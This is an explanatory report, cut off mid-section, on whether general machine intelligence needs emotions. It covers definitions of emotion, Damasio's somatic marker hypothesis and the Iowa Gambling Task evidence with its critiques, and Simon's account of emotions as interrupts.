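# Whether General Machine Intelligence Needs Emotions

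## What counts as an emotion, and what "necessary" could mean

Since the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy have disagreed about whether a machine with general intelligence would need emotions. General intelligence here means the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones, at about the level of a capable human or above. Some researchers think emotion performs functions that every intelligent system needs. Others expect such a machine to develop emotions whether or not its builders want it to. Still others regard emotion as a feature of animals with a particular evolutionary history, which an engineer may copy or leave out. Part of the disagreement is about how minds work, and much of the rest arises because people use the words "emotion" and "necessary" in quite different senses.

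For most of Western history, the question would have seemed odd. Plato and Aristotle treated emotion as an important source of irrationality, and the Stoics thought people should control or eliminate most of their emotions. David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, was the notable exception. On the majority view, a machine that reasoned without emotion would have been an improvement on people. The entry on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the change to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argued independently, in 1987 and 1994, that emotions matter to how people make decisions. Most emotion theorists now think that emotions have some important function. If they do, the question is whether a machine that has to perform the same function would also need emotions.

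### One case of fear, taken apart

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of emotion. *What are emotions?* (Scherer, 2005) mentions a review that had collected more than a hundred definitions by 1981. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2000) describes a person alone at night who notices signs of a possible attacker, human or animal, and lists ten kinds of change that follow. For this report, that list and Scherer's components of emotion can be reduced to six parts: an appraisal, a change in the body, a shift of attention, a readiness to act, an outward expression and a feeling.

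Appraisal is an assessment of how an event affects one's goals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* describes two people who lose their jobs, one of whom responds with anger and the other with joy because they see the event differently. A machine can appraise events without the other five parts of emotion. For example, software that monitors a power station and ranks each fault by the output it threatens is appraising events without any bodily response.

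In a frightened person, adrenalin spikes and blood leaves the digestive tract. The heart speeds up if the person needs to run, or slows down if they need to keep still. A robot could have a rough counterpart if it diverted power from its arms to its wheels. Software on a server has little counterpart beyond drawing more computing power. These changes do not depend on an appraisal, since a simple timer could set them off in the robot.

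Attention moves to sounds that the person would ordinarily ignore. Cosmides and Tooby describe a shift in detection thresholds, in which people react on less evidence and so catch more real threats but also raise more false alarms. Weighing the harm of each kind of error would lead to the same shift. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *p* be the chance, before any sound, that somebody is following, and suppose that missing a real stalker is 100 times as bad as a needless scare. Reacting is then the better choice whenever a stalker would be more than (1/100) × (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to make such a sound as the wind would. At midday, with *p* at 1 in 1,000, that figure is about ten. At night, with *p* at 1 in 50, it falls to about one half, so it is better to react even to a sound that the wind is almost twice as likely to make. A burglar alarm can be set to trigger more easily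 after dark for the same reason, and it has no other feature of fear.

Readiness to act means that a frightened person is already partly prepared to hide, flee, fight or freeze. Hunger fades, as does interest in other goals, such as practising a new skill. A delivery robot that loaded an escape route and kept its motors running would have this kind of readiness. Expression, such as an alarm cry or a frightened face, is the easiest part to separate from the others, because an animator can make a face on a screen look terrified when none of the other parts are present.

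That leaves the feeling, what it is like for the person to be afraid. No agreed test can establish whether a machine has this. Cosmides and Tooby leave it out of their definition because, they argue, people often behave as if they have an emotion while denying that they feel it. Scherer includes feeling as one of five components, and he complains that William James caused confusion in 1884 by asking what an emotion is when he meant to ask what a feeling is.

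A machine could have any of the first five parts alone. Cosmides and Tooby think emotion is distinctive because the parts change together. A mind contains many specialised programs, they argue, and some of these conflict. Nobody can sleep and run from a lion at once, for example. In their account, an emotion is a higher-level program that switches some of the others on, switches others off and adjusts the rest to suit one kind of situation. Scherer similarly defines emotion as a synchronised change in all or most of five bodily and mental subsystems, in response to an event that the organism evaluates as relevant to its major concerns. By either account, a machine that had every part of fear would not be afraid if each part ran independently.

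Cosmides and Tooby say that where mental programs can run independently without conflict, there would have been no selection pressure for an emotion. Their theory implies that emotions would also serve no purpose in a machine whose parts never competed for anything. Whether a general intelligence could be such a machine is a separate question.

Philosophers call the question of which parts of an emotion are essential the "problem of parts", and whether machines can have emotions depends largely on the answer. James held that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. If he was right, a machine that feels nothing has no emotions. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls this reasoning the naïve argument: emotion requires the capacity to feel, machines cannot feel, so machines cannot have emotions. He disputes the first premise, arguing that some emotions consist in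 a judgement and that a machine with general intelligence could be angry by making the judgement that belongs to anger. He does not extend this to rage, which he thinks is essentially tied to a feeling.

Identifying emotions with judgements is difficult because people often make the same judgements without emotion. A magistrate can sincerely find that a defendant has seriously wronged someone without being angry. The Open Encyclopedia entry notes that evaluative judgements need not be emotions, so those who identify emotions with judgements have to add something, such as a feeling or a motivation. If they add a feeling, the naïve argument applies to Vaidya's machine again. A motivation seems a better candidate for a machine, but regret and relief are a problem for motivational theories because they concern a past that no action can change.

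When asking whether intelligence needs emotions, it helps to define emotion in a way that leaves open whether the system feels it. An emotion here is a short-lived response to something that matters to the system. It changes attention, readiness to act and usually bodily state, and humans usually feel it. "Felt experience" means what it is like, if anything, for the system to be in a state. A "functional emotion" is a state that performs some of the functions of an emotion, whether or not the system feels it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Artificial Emotion*, their survey of attempts to build such states into machines, and state that they do not mean the machines feel anything in the way people do.

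### What emotion is easily confused with

Affect includes emotions, moods, desires, likes and dislikes. A mood is not about one particular thing. Scherer describes moods as low in intensity, often without an obvious cause, and able to last for hours or days, whereas an emotion has to be short because it mobilises so much of the organism at once. He does not count love as an emotion, because loving someone is a lasting attitude that makes episodes of joy or fear more likely. Similarly, "she is afraid of dogs" can describe a lasting tendency to feel fear, so it can be true while she is asleep.

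A preference is a ranking of one outcome over another that shows in the system's choices. A goal is an outcome that a system works to bring about. Priority is the order in which competing goals get the system's limited time and attention. For the person who hears the rustle, only the priority of dinner changes. She still prefers Thai food to Italian and still has the goal of getting dinner.

Three simple devices illustrate what the definitions include and exclude. A thermostat compares room temperature with a set point and turns on the heater when the room is too cold. It has a goal in a thin sense, and it does something like homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature within the range it needs to survive. But it handles only one quantity, with one response. It has no attention to shift and no rival activity to drop, so a cold room cannot cause anything resembling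 an emotion in it.

A chess program gives each position a score, say +1.5 when White's advantage is worth a pawn and a half, and chooses moves that lead to better scores for its own side. This is a preference, and arguably also an appraisal, since the score estimates how the position bears on winning. When an opponent springs a trap and the score drops sharply, the program mostly keeps searching and scoring positions in the same way. Some programs take longer over a move after such a drop, which is a small part of what alarm does to a human player. By Scherer's definition, an emotion requires most of the player's subsystems to change together, so a change in thinking time alone would not qualify.

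The robot that retreats when its battery is low is harder to classify. If it obeys a single rule, "below 20 per cent, return to the dock", it works like a thermostat with an added interrupt, a signal that stops the current activity so that something more urgent can go ahead. Li and colleagues describe a richer case. The iCub, a child-sized humanoid used in research, cuts back some activities and moves more cautiously as its charge falls. According to their survey, nobody had programmed this as an emotion, and it came about because an empty battery threatened the robot's task. "Functional affect" seems a fair description, because several behaviours change together in response to something that matters for what the robot is doing. It seems more like hunger or an anxious mood than fear, since the battery drains gradually, with no event to react to, and the caution lasts as long as the shortage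 does. A robot that stopped what it was doing to check its power supply when the voltage suddenly fell would be showing something closer to fear.

### General intelligence

Definitions of general intelligence vary nearly as much. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists, among others, a 1997 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Gubrud, who asked for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over essentially any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose to measure it with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. François Chollet, an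 AI researcher, prefers to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

None of these definitions mentions emotion, but some are more likely to involve it than others. Valuable work includes nursing, teaching and selling, and a machine that outperformed people at most of it would probably have to recognise emotions and perhaps display them. Under Chollet's measure, emotion would matter only if it made learning more efficient. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes the use of humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not amount to generality.

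That may be so, but the dispute about emotion needs only a rough standard. The definition in the opening paragraph supplies one and leaves open whether a machine needs emotions. Adding "including the problem of grieving as people grieve" to the list of problems would be a mistake, because the machine would then need emotions by definition.

### Five claims inside one word

People who say that a general intelligence must have emotions may mean any of three things, and there are two different ways to disagree with them.

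The constitutive claim is that emotion is part of what intelligence is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. Damasio comes close to this claim for human beings, since he holds that emotion is part of how human reason works. Building a clever machine without emotions could not refute the strict version, because its defenders would reply that the machine was not really intelligent, however many problems it solved. This makes the strict version not very informative. If general intelligence means problem-solving ability, emotion is not part of the meaning, and defenders of the constitutive claim need an argument about how minds work.

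The requirement claim is an argument of that sort. On this view, the definition of intelligence doesn't include emotion, but any workable design with limited time, memory and energy will still need it. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a similar case in 1967. A single real machine with general intelligence and no emotions would refute the claim, but an imaginary reasoner with unlimited resources would not.

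According to the by-product claim, emotions come with intelligence whether or not they contribute to it. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on AI, has argued that the mechanisms an intelligent robot needs would also produce emotions. A by-product is an effect of a mechanism that is neither the mechanism's purpose nor part of how it works. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of physical damage from prolonged stress. The damage arguably comes with the system that prepares people to fight or flee, but it doesn't help them do either.

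The by-product claim and the requirement claim both imply that every general intelligence will have emotions. Only the requirement claim implies that emotion contributes to the intelligence, so that a system deprived of it would get worse at solving problems. An unavoidable by-product is still a necessary condition in the logician's thin sense, where A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A. Suppose that a mechanism for switching between tasks is indispensable, and that it also produces something like anxiety. The switching is then a requirement, but the anxiety might contribute nothing, like the heat of a computer chip, which every chip in use produces and engineers spend money to remove. Finding emotions in every intelligent machine would therefore not show that any of the machines needed them. Conversely, an indispensable feature may not arise automatically, as with the brakes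 of a car, which have to be designed.

According to the replaceability claim, emotion serves useful functions, but something else could serve them. Cosmides and Tooby's theory gives some support to the idea that emotion is useful. If natural selection built the emotions, they were useful in situations that human ancestors met repeatedly, though other solutions may also have been possible. Li and colleagues' position only partly fits the replaceability claim. They describe advantages that emotion-like states might give machines, and treat human emotion as a source of engineering ideas, as the brain was for artificial neural networks. But they argue much more for emotion's usefulness than for the possibility of a substitute, and they also report that a growing number of researchers consider emotion essential to general intelligence.

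Suppose engineers replace fear with a scheduler that detects threats, suspends other tasks, redirects the sensors and prepares an escape. They may say that the machine works without fear, but a critic can answer that they have built fear, since the scheduler meets the definition of a functional emotion. Whether the machine refutes or confirms the claim that general intelligence requires emotions then depends on how much of human fear the word "emotion" has to cover, which no experiment can settle. For each job that emotion does in people, it is more useful to ask whether a general intelligence needs that job done and whether only an emotion could do it.

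The last position, the irrelevance claim, is that emotion has no bearing on general intelligence. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that giving robots human-like emotions would take a special effort beyond making them intelligent. Li and colleagues report critics who say that in many AI systems emotion has nothing to do with the core task and only adds overhead. They cite an experiment by Hamacher and colleagues on a robot assembly task, in which people found a robot that apologised and showed emotion more personable than a neutral one, but the job took significantly longer. This result counts against emotional display in an assembly robot, but it has little bearing on internal states that shift attention or reorder priorities, which such a robot could have without displaying emotion.

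### Two meanings of "engineered separately"

The phrase "engineered separately" is also ambiguous. It can mean that engineers build a general intelligence without emotion, or that they add emotion to an intelligence that already works. Vaidya mentions a fictional example of the second, the android Data in *Star Trek*, who installs a chip that enables him to have emotions.

If Data was generally intelligent before the chip, his intelligence did not require emotion. So anyone who thinks emotion could be added to a general intelligence must also think general intelligence is possible without it. The reverse does not follow, because engineers might build an emotionless intelligence and then be unable to add emotions to it. An emotion in Cosmides and Tooby's sense adjusts perception, memory, inference, goals and movement all at once, and a system with no central point from which to adjust all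 of these might need to be completely rebuilt.

Engineers have already added emotion modules to working systems. Li and colleagues describe a learning network whose designers gave each stored pattern a position on two scales of emotion, so that the network groups and recalls patterns partly by emotional similarity. It reached 51.1 per cent accuracy on one data set, against 46.1 per cent for a version without the emotional part, and 89.3 against 80.0 per cent on another. The gain on the first set, EmotiW, is unsurprising because the data come from a competition in recognising human emotions. Sidler and colleagues gave a robot's route planner an emotional state that altered its speed and how close it went to objects. The survey reports significant differences in speed and completion time, which is evidence that the module affected the robot's behaviour but not that it made the robot better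 at its job. Both systems are narrow, and adding an emotion-like state to a route planner is very different from adding one to a general intelligence. Even if such an addition helps, that is little evidence about whether a general intelligence could work without it.

| Claim | What it asserts | A defender |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Emotion is part of what intelligence is | Antonio Damasio, for human reason |
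| Requirement | Any workable design with limited resources needs emotion | Herbert Simon |
| By-product | Emotion unavoidably comes along with intelligence | Aaron Sloman |
| Replaceability | Emotion is useful, but something else could do its work | Li and colleagues, chiefly for the usefulness |
| Irrelevance | Emotion has no bearing on general intelligence | John McCarthy |

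## What patients with damaged emotions show

The most commonly cited evidence for the view that reasoning needs emotion comes from patients with damage to one region at the front of the brain. The best known is a man Damasio calls Elliot, who was successful in business and family life until he developed a brain tumour. The tumour and the operation that followed destroyed both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex and some related areas. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets.

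Elliot did well on psychological tests. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) lists normal results for working memory, attention, mental flexibility, estimation and judging how recently something had happened. He also had normal knowledge of social situations, and he scored above average on many tasks. Outside the laboratory, he could not plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. *Damasio's Error* (Sloman) adds that he persisted with unimportant tasks and could not choose between two equally good options when the choice mattered. He ended up poor, without a steady job or his family.

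Whether Elliot still had general intelligence depends on the standard. He would probably do well on the kind of psychological test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for measuring AGI. By OpenAI's standard, which concerns economically valuable work, he had lost much of it, since he could not keep a job.

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa later found that Elliot and similar patients had trouble expressing emotions and experiencing feelings. Their bodies also responded abnormally to emotional material, though not to neutral material. Damasio proposed that the loss of emotion caused their bad decisions. He saw the same pattern in Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who in 1848 survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his skull. Gage seemed as intelligent as before, but he could no longer keep a job, he took financial risks and his family relationships broke down. Historical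 evidence of this kind is thin, and Damasio's account of Gage has critics.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

A somatic marker is a bodily signal, learned from past outcomes, that marks an option as good or bad before the person has reasoned it through. Suppose a man is thinking of going into business with an acquaintance who once cheated him. Being cheated upset him, and his brain linked dealings of that kind to the state his body was in at the time. When he now imagines signing a contract, his ventromedial prefrontal cortex uses this link to bring back part of that bodily state. His stomach may tighten, and his brain treats the change as a warning.

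The warning makes him less likely to sign and helps keep the matter in his attention and working memory. If he has twenty possible partners in mind, markers let him drop most of them at once and weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the few that remain. Damasio therefore thinks that emotion reduces a problem to a size that reasoning can handle, rather than replacing reasoning, especially when the situation is complex and uncertain.

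Damasio adds two qualifications, which make the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test. First, the signal can affect the man's choice without giving him a gut feeling. Second, his stomach need not actually tighten, because the brain can simulate the bodily change it expects and respond to the simulation. Damasio calls this shortcut the "as-if loop" and the route through the body the "body loop".

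A person without markers would have to rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. When a situation is too uncertain to analyse fully, Damasio expects such a person either to put off the decision endlessly or to choose something that most people would dismiss immediately. This is a fair description of Elliot, but Damasio devised the hypothesis to explain patients like him, so it needed an independent test.

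### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara and others in Damasio's group designed a card game to reproduce the patients' difficulty in the laboratory. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to win as much as possible. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player does not know this in advance. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

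| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck B pay $100 each but carry one penalty of $1,250, for a net loss of $250, or $25 a card. Ten cards from deck D pay $50 each and carry one penalty of $250, for a net gain of $250, or $25 a card. At those rates, a player who took all 100 cards from deck B would lose $2,500, more than the original stake. Bechara's group thought players could not calculate these averages as they played, so anyone who did well would have to rely on something more like intuition.

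In 1994 the group compared six patients, whose damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B to the end. Elliot played several times and never learned, whereas healthy people improved when they played again.

Two years later the group measured skin conductance, a rough indicator of bodily arousal that rises when a person sweats slightly. The seven patients and 12 healthy players all reacted after winning or losing. The healthy players soon also began to react in the seconds before they picked a card, and they reacted more strongly before picking from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response. Bechara and his colleagues interpreted the response as a sign of the somatic marker.

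In a third study in 1997, the group repeatedly interrupted the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players seemed to start choosing well, and sweating ahead of bad choices, before they could say which decks were good. About three of the healthy players never clearly understood the game but still played normally. Three of the six patients kept choosing badly even after they clearly understood it.

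This last finding is probably the best laboratory evidence for Damasio's view, because it reproduces Elliot's combination of sound knowledge and bad choices, but it comes from only three people. A later experiment makes it less likely that the patients simply found large wins irresistible. In that version, the good decks carried larger immediate penalties but paid even larger rewards later, and patients still played worse than healthy people.

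### What the players knew

People often fail to mention what they know when a question is vague or when they are not yet sure of the answer. Bechara's group had asked players to tell them everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that these questions had missed much of what the players knew. They gave the game to 40 students. After the first 20 cards and then after every ten, half the students answered the original questions and half answered a detailed questionnaire.

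In the questionnaire, players rated each deck and named the one they would choose if they had to stay with it. They also estimated each deck's average result, the size of its wins, the number of losses in ten cards and the average size of those losses. Maia and McClelland could then check whether players' beliefs justified their choices. For example, someone who believed that deck B won $100 a card and lost $1,250 on one card in ten should expect $100 − (1/10) × $1,250 = −$25 a card, which is the deck's true average.

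Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Decks A and B pay better than C and D early in the game because of the order of the cards, and a player can only go by the cards seen so far. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results for that player up to that point.

At every interruption, most players could identify one of their two best decks. They tended to report the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because some were still exploring the other decks. Almost all the players who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. These answers remove the main reason for thinking that an unconscious signal guided the players, but they do not show that conscious knowledge did, because people can have knowledge without using it. Maia and McClelland accept this, and claim only that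 healthy people's play can be explained without somatic markers.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reply that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal assists a decision, and does not depend on how much the player consciously knows. They point again to the patients who understood the game but played it badly, and ask why these patients did not sweat before a bad choice if sweating simply reflects conscious knowledge.

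Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. The damage might have cut the connections from knowledge to action as well as those from knowledge to the sweat glands. In that case the patients would know which decks were bad but choose them anyway, and they would not sweat beforehand, even though sweating had never guided anyone's choices. The gambling results fit this explanation as well as they fit Damasio's.

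The sweating is also hard to interpret. In the original game, the bad decks also have the larger swings between winning and losing, so players might be reacting to risk rather than to long-run losses. Tomb and colleagues altered the game so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. Damasio's group replied that the response could have been a positive marker in the new game and a negative one in the old. This is possible, but if sweating can mark a deck as either good or bad, players would need some other bodily signal to know which it meant. Maia and McClelland note that the group had not found one.

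Healthy players also choose less sensibly than the hypothesis requires. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the choices of the same 40 students. Those who answered the original questions had taken an average of 27 cards from deck B and about 14 from deck A, although the two decks are equally bad in the long run. Those who answered the detailed questionnaire had taken about 22 from deck B and 14 from deck A. Deck B wins without a penalty nine times in ten, which people seem to like. The two groups averaged only 59 and 64 of their 100 cards from the good decks, where random choice would have given 50. If healthy people have somatic markers that steer them away from long-term losses, they do not work very well in this game.

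### Reordered decks

Deck B gives eight straight wins of $100 before the $1,250 penalty. Anybody who judges by the first few cards will like it and then have to change course. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients' difficulty is in changing course. They cite an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues, in which people learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone, until the experimenters reversed the rule. Patients with damage low in the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed but kept responding in the old way.

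Fellows and Farah (2005) applied this idea to the gambling task. They reordered the cards within each deck so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start, and changed nothing else. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Damasio's hypothesis seems to predict that they would still do badly, because the reordered game leaves players just as uncertain and the patients should be just as short of somatic markers.

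Bechara and colleagues reply that a person needs a "stop" signal to give up a habit that used to be rewarded, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They add that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. This reply defends the hypothesis by narrowing it. Somatic markers were supposed to help with complex and uncertain decisions in general, such as choosing a business partner, but here they would only help people abandon a course of action that has stopped working.

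Maia and McClelland (2005) doubt that markers are needed even for that. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also makes it hard to adapt when a rule reverses. The brain could therefore send the "stop" signal straight to the striatum without involving the body.

### Whether the body has to take part

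A more direct test of the bodily part of the hypothesis uses people whose brains are intact but get little feedback from their bodies. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate. Heims and colleagues reported in 2004 that people with this disease played the gambling task normally. North and O'Carroll had reported the same in 2001 for people with high spinal cord injuries, although such injuries leave some routes from body to brain open, including the vagus nerve.

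Damasio can reply that both groups still have the as-if loop. Most of these people had normal bodies for years, so their brains may have learned to simulate the missing reactions. Studies of people with damaged nerves could not easily refute this. But if this is right, good decisions depend on the brain having some internal signal of how good or bad an option is, even without a bodily reaction at the time. It is then less clear why that signal should have to represent the body.

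Later reviewers have mostly criticized the proposed role of bodily feedback. Dunn and colleagues found little evidence that it causes good play, though they thought Damasio's account of which brain areas are involved had reasonable support. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, describes the hypothesis as a weakened version of William James's theory that emotions are feelings of bodily change. The brain has to evaluate an event before the body can react to it, so it already has the evaluation that the bodily reaction is supposed to supply.

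### When less emotion paid better

Damasio described a patient with ventromedial damage who drove safely across a patch of ice where other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was a mistake, and fear did not stop him from acting on that knowledge. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, including Damasio and Bechara, tested whether a lack of fear could also help people make decisions about money.

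The researchers studied 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion: eight to the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the ventromedial region), four to the insular or somatosensory cortex and three to the amygdala. The comparison groups were 19 healthy people and seven patients with brain damage elsewhere. Each person received $20 and decided 20 times whether to invest $1 on a coin toss. Those who invested lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. Investing therefore returned $1.25 on average, compared with the $1 they could keep, and someone who invested every time had only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

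| | Emotion-related damage | Healthy | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups began by investing often, but the healthy people and the patients with other damage became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing. Coin tosses are independent, so the last toss gave them no reason to change. The patients with damaged emotional areas invested at almost the same rate after a loss as after a win.

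The difference in earnings overstates their advantage. Given the odds of the game, people who invest in 83.7 per cent of rounds should finish with about $24.20 on average, and people who invest in 57.6 per cent with about $22.90. The expected gap is $1.30, less than half of the observed $2.90. Luck probably accounts for the rest, and it also seems to account for the poor result of the seven patients with other damage, who invested slightly more often than the healthy people but earned less. The investment rates are better evidence because they depend less on how the coins fell.

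The patients may not have been reasoning better than anyone else. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which a general willingness to keep taking risks would lose money, while the same willingness would make money with the coin. The coin's odds were also known from the start, whereas the card players had to learn the odds as they played. Shiv and colleagues note this difference and leave open whether emotion helps when the odds are unknown and hinders when they are known. In either case, normal emotion made people worse at a simple problem with a calculable answer, so it does not improve every decision.

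### The horn and the starter motor

Sloman objects to the logic of Damasio's argument, and his objection would apply even if every experiment had supported Damasio. He summarises the argument as saying that frontal lobe damage impairs both emotion and intelligence, so intelligence requires emotion. He compares this to arguing that a car needs a working horn to start, because damage to the battery stops the horn from working and the car from starting. The horn and the starter motor both need the battery, but neither needs the other, and a car with its horn disconnected will still start.

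Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, argues that two abilities may depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other. For Elliot, the common mechanism might be whatever the brain uses to connect a judgement about an option with a response to it. Losing it would leave him both emotionally flat and unable to act on what he knew.

Producing bodily reactions and making sound choices may not share a mechanism. Anatomists divide the ventromedial region into nearly a dozen areas, and Maia and McClelland suggest that patients lose both abilities together simply because a tumour or stroke usually damages several of these areas. When they wrote, nobody had yet separated the two abilities in that region, but researchers had done so in the amygdala, where one part produces automatic bodily reactions to a threat and another controls learned actions.

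Damasio's best reply is that his case never rested on one site of damage. The 15 patients in the investment study had damage in quite different places, and all of them had done badly on the gambling task. When disrupting emotion at different sites is followed by the same poor decisions, a connection between emotion and decision-making begins to look likely. The patients' normal test results also make it less likely that the shared mechanism is something general, such as memory or attention.

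That is a good reply, though it doesn't settle the matter. Brain areas generally do more than one thing, and the insula and amygdala may contribute something other than emotion to a card game. Damage outside the emotional areas can also spoil performance. Bechara and colleagues agree that patients with damage higher up in the frontal lobes, in the dorsolateral region, may fail the task, which they put down to poor working memory. (The seven comparison patients in the investment study had dorsolateral damage and had played the gambling task well, so even this pattern is not consistent.)

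Damasio's defenders could also say that the common mechanism is emotion, since a system that marks options as good or bad, and moves a person towards some and away from others, does what emotions do, whatever the person feels. Sloman thinks this wins the argument by redefining "emotion". Everybody agrees that an intelligent agent needs some preferences in order to choose, and calling every preference an emotion would make Damasio's conclusion true but uninteresting. Sloman adds that people can learn to settle conflicts between their motives calmly, by applying preferences or principles. This appeal to experience is weaker than his logical point, since Damasio allows for markers that people do not notice.

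Sloman does not claim to have shown that Damasio's conclusion is false, even for people. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, separate the research on patients, which suggests that emotion has a key role in practical decisions, from the somatic marker hypothesis, which is one proposed explanation of that role. The hypothesis has weaker support than the more general idea. Its defenders, according to the 2015 review *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, reply that none of the criticisms is fatal and that other kinds of data support it. The evidence shows that a person can keep a high IQ but lose the ability to run their life, and that the brain areas responsible are closely involved in emotion. There is much weaker evidence that the loss of emotion causes the harm.

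### From patients to machines

If Damasio is right that Elliot failed because he had lost his emotions, this tells us how human brains make decisions. Another design might make them differently, just as an electric car runs without the fuel pump that a petrol car needs. To establish the requirement claim, that any workable general intelligence needs emotion, one would have to show that every design faces the problem that emotion solves in people, and that nothing else could solve it.

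A short program could do well at the gambling task without emotions. It could take ten cards from each deck, record the average result and then stay with the deck that had the best average. By the payoffs above, it would break even on the first 40 cards, because its gains from the two good decks would equal its losses from the two bad ones. If the later cards paid at the same rates, the remaining 60 would earn 60 × $25 = $1,500. At those rates, the students who answered the detailed questionnaire would have made about $680 on average, and those who answered the original questions about $430. The program needs a preference for more money over less, which its programmer supplies. But it has no body and nothing that changes its attention or its readiness to act, so it has no functional emotion as defined here.

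The program wouldn't have helped Elliot much. The card game offers four options, a score after every choice and 100 attempts. A man choosing a business partner has an open-ended list of candidates, may not learn for years whether he chose well, and has to decide when to stop deliberating. A general intelligence would face similar problems and need some way to judge options before seeing the results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a case like Elliot's to suggest that emotions do this for people, roughly as a value function, which estimates future reward, does for a machine. Damasio's later proposal for machines with feelings starts from the needs of a vulnerable body and does not depend on the card game.

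Engineers may learn more from the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway than from the somatic marker hypothesis. The card-counting program cannot fail in this way because it acts directly on its estimates, but a larger system could if one part formed judgements, another selected actions, and the connection between them were poor. A general intelligence with separate parts for judgement and action would need a working connection between them. Studies of brain damage cannot show whether that connection has to be an emotion, because no surgeon has been able to give a patient like Elliot a substitute for what he lost and see whether his decisions improved.

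## Limited attention: emotions as interrupts and as filters of relevance

Any general intelligence would have limited time and processing power, whether or not its design resembled a human brain. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter that applies Herbert Simon's theory of emotion to AI, allows that an agent with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power might not need emotions, but real machines will have neither. In 1967 Simon argued that emotion makes a busy mind drop one task for something more urgent. Twenty years later Ronald de Sousa argued that emotion also keeps a mind from having to consider everything it knows.

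### Simon's argument

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) replied to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that human thinking is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once, and that computer programs lacked both features. Simon agreed that this was true of the programs of his day and tried to show how a program could have both. He was writing about human behaviour, but his argument should apply to any system that fits its premises.

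The argument assumes that the mind does only a few things at a time, has many needs, and faces threats and opportunities it cannot predict. Simon puts numbers on the first assumption, saying that in a tenth of a second, about the time the simplest reflex takes, mental processes affect only about seven items in memory. His evidence is partly that people can attend to very little at once. He also argues that parallel parts which depend on each other need a coordinator, which must itself work one step at a time.

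A processor that does one thing at a time needs rules for when to stop working on a goal, or the first goal it takes up will occupy it forever. Simon lists four. A delivery robot looking for a route could stop when it has found the shortest one, which Simon calls achieving its aspiration. It could "satisfice" by taking the first route that is good enough, such as any under 12 minutes. It could stop out of "impatience" after two seconds and use the best route so far, or out of "discouragement" after all its methods have failed. Despite their emotional names, impatience and discouragement can be implemented with just a clock and a counter, and Simon notes that chess programs already had rules like these.

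Someone still has to set the time limits. Two seconds may be plenty for choosing a route but is far too short for choosing a business partner. A planner can avoid part of this difficulty by keeping a usable plan ready and improving it for as long as time allows. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, point out that people often plan this way and that computer scientists call such procedures "anytime algorithms".

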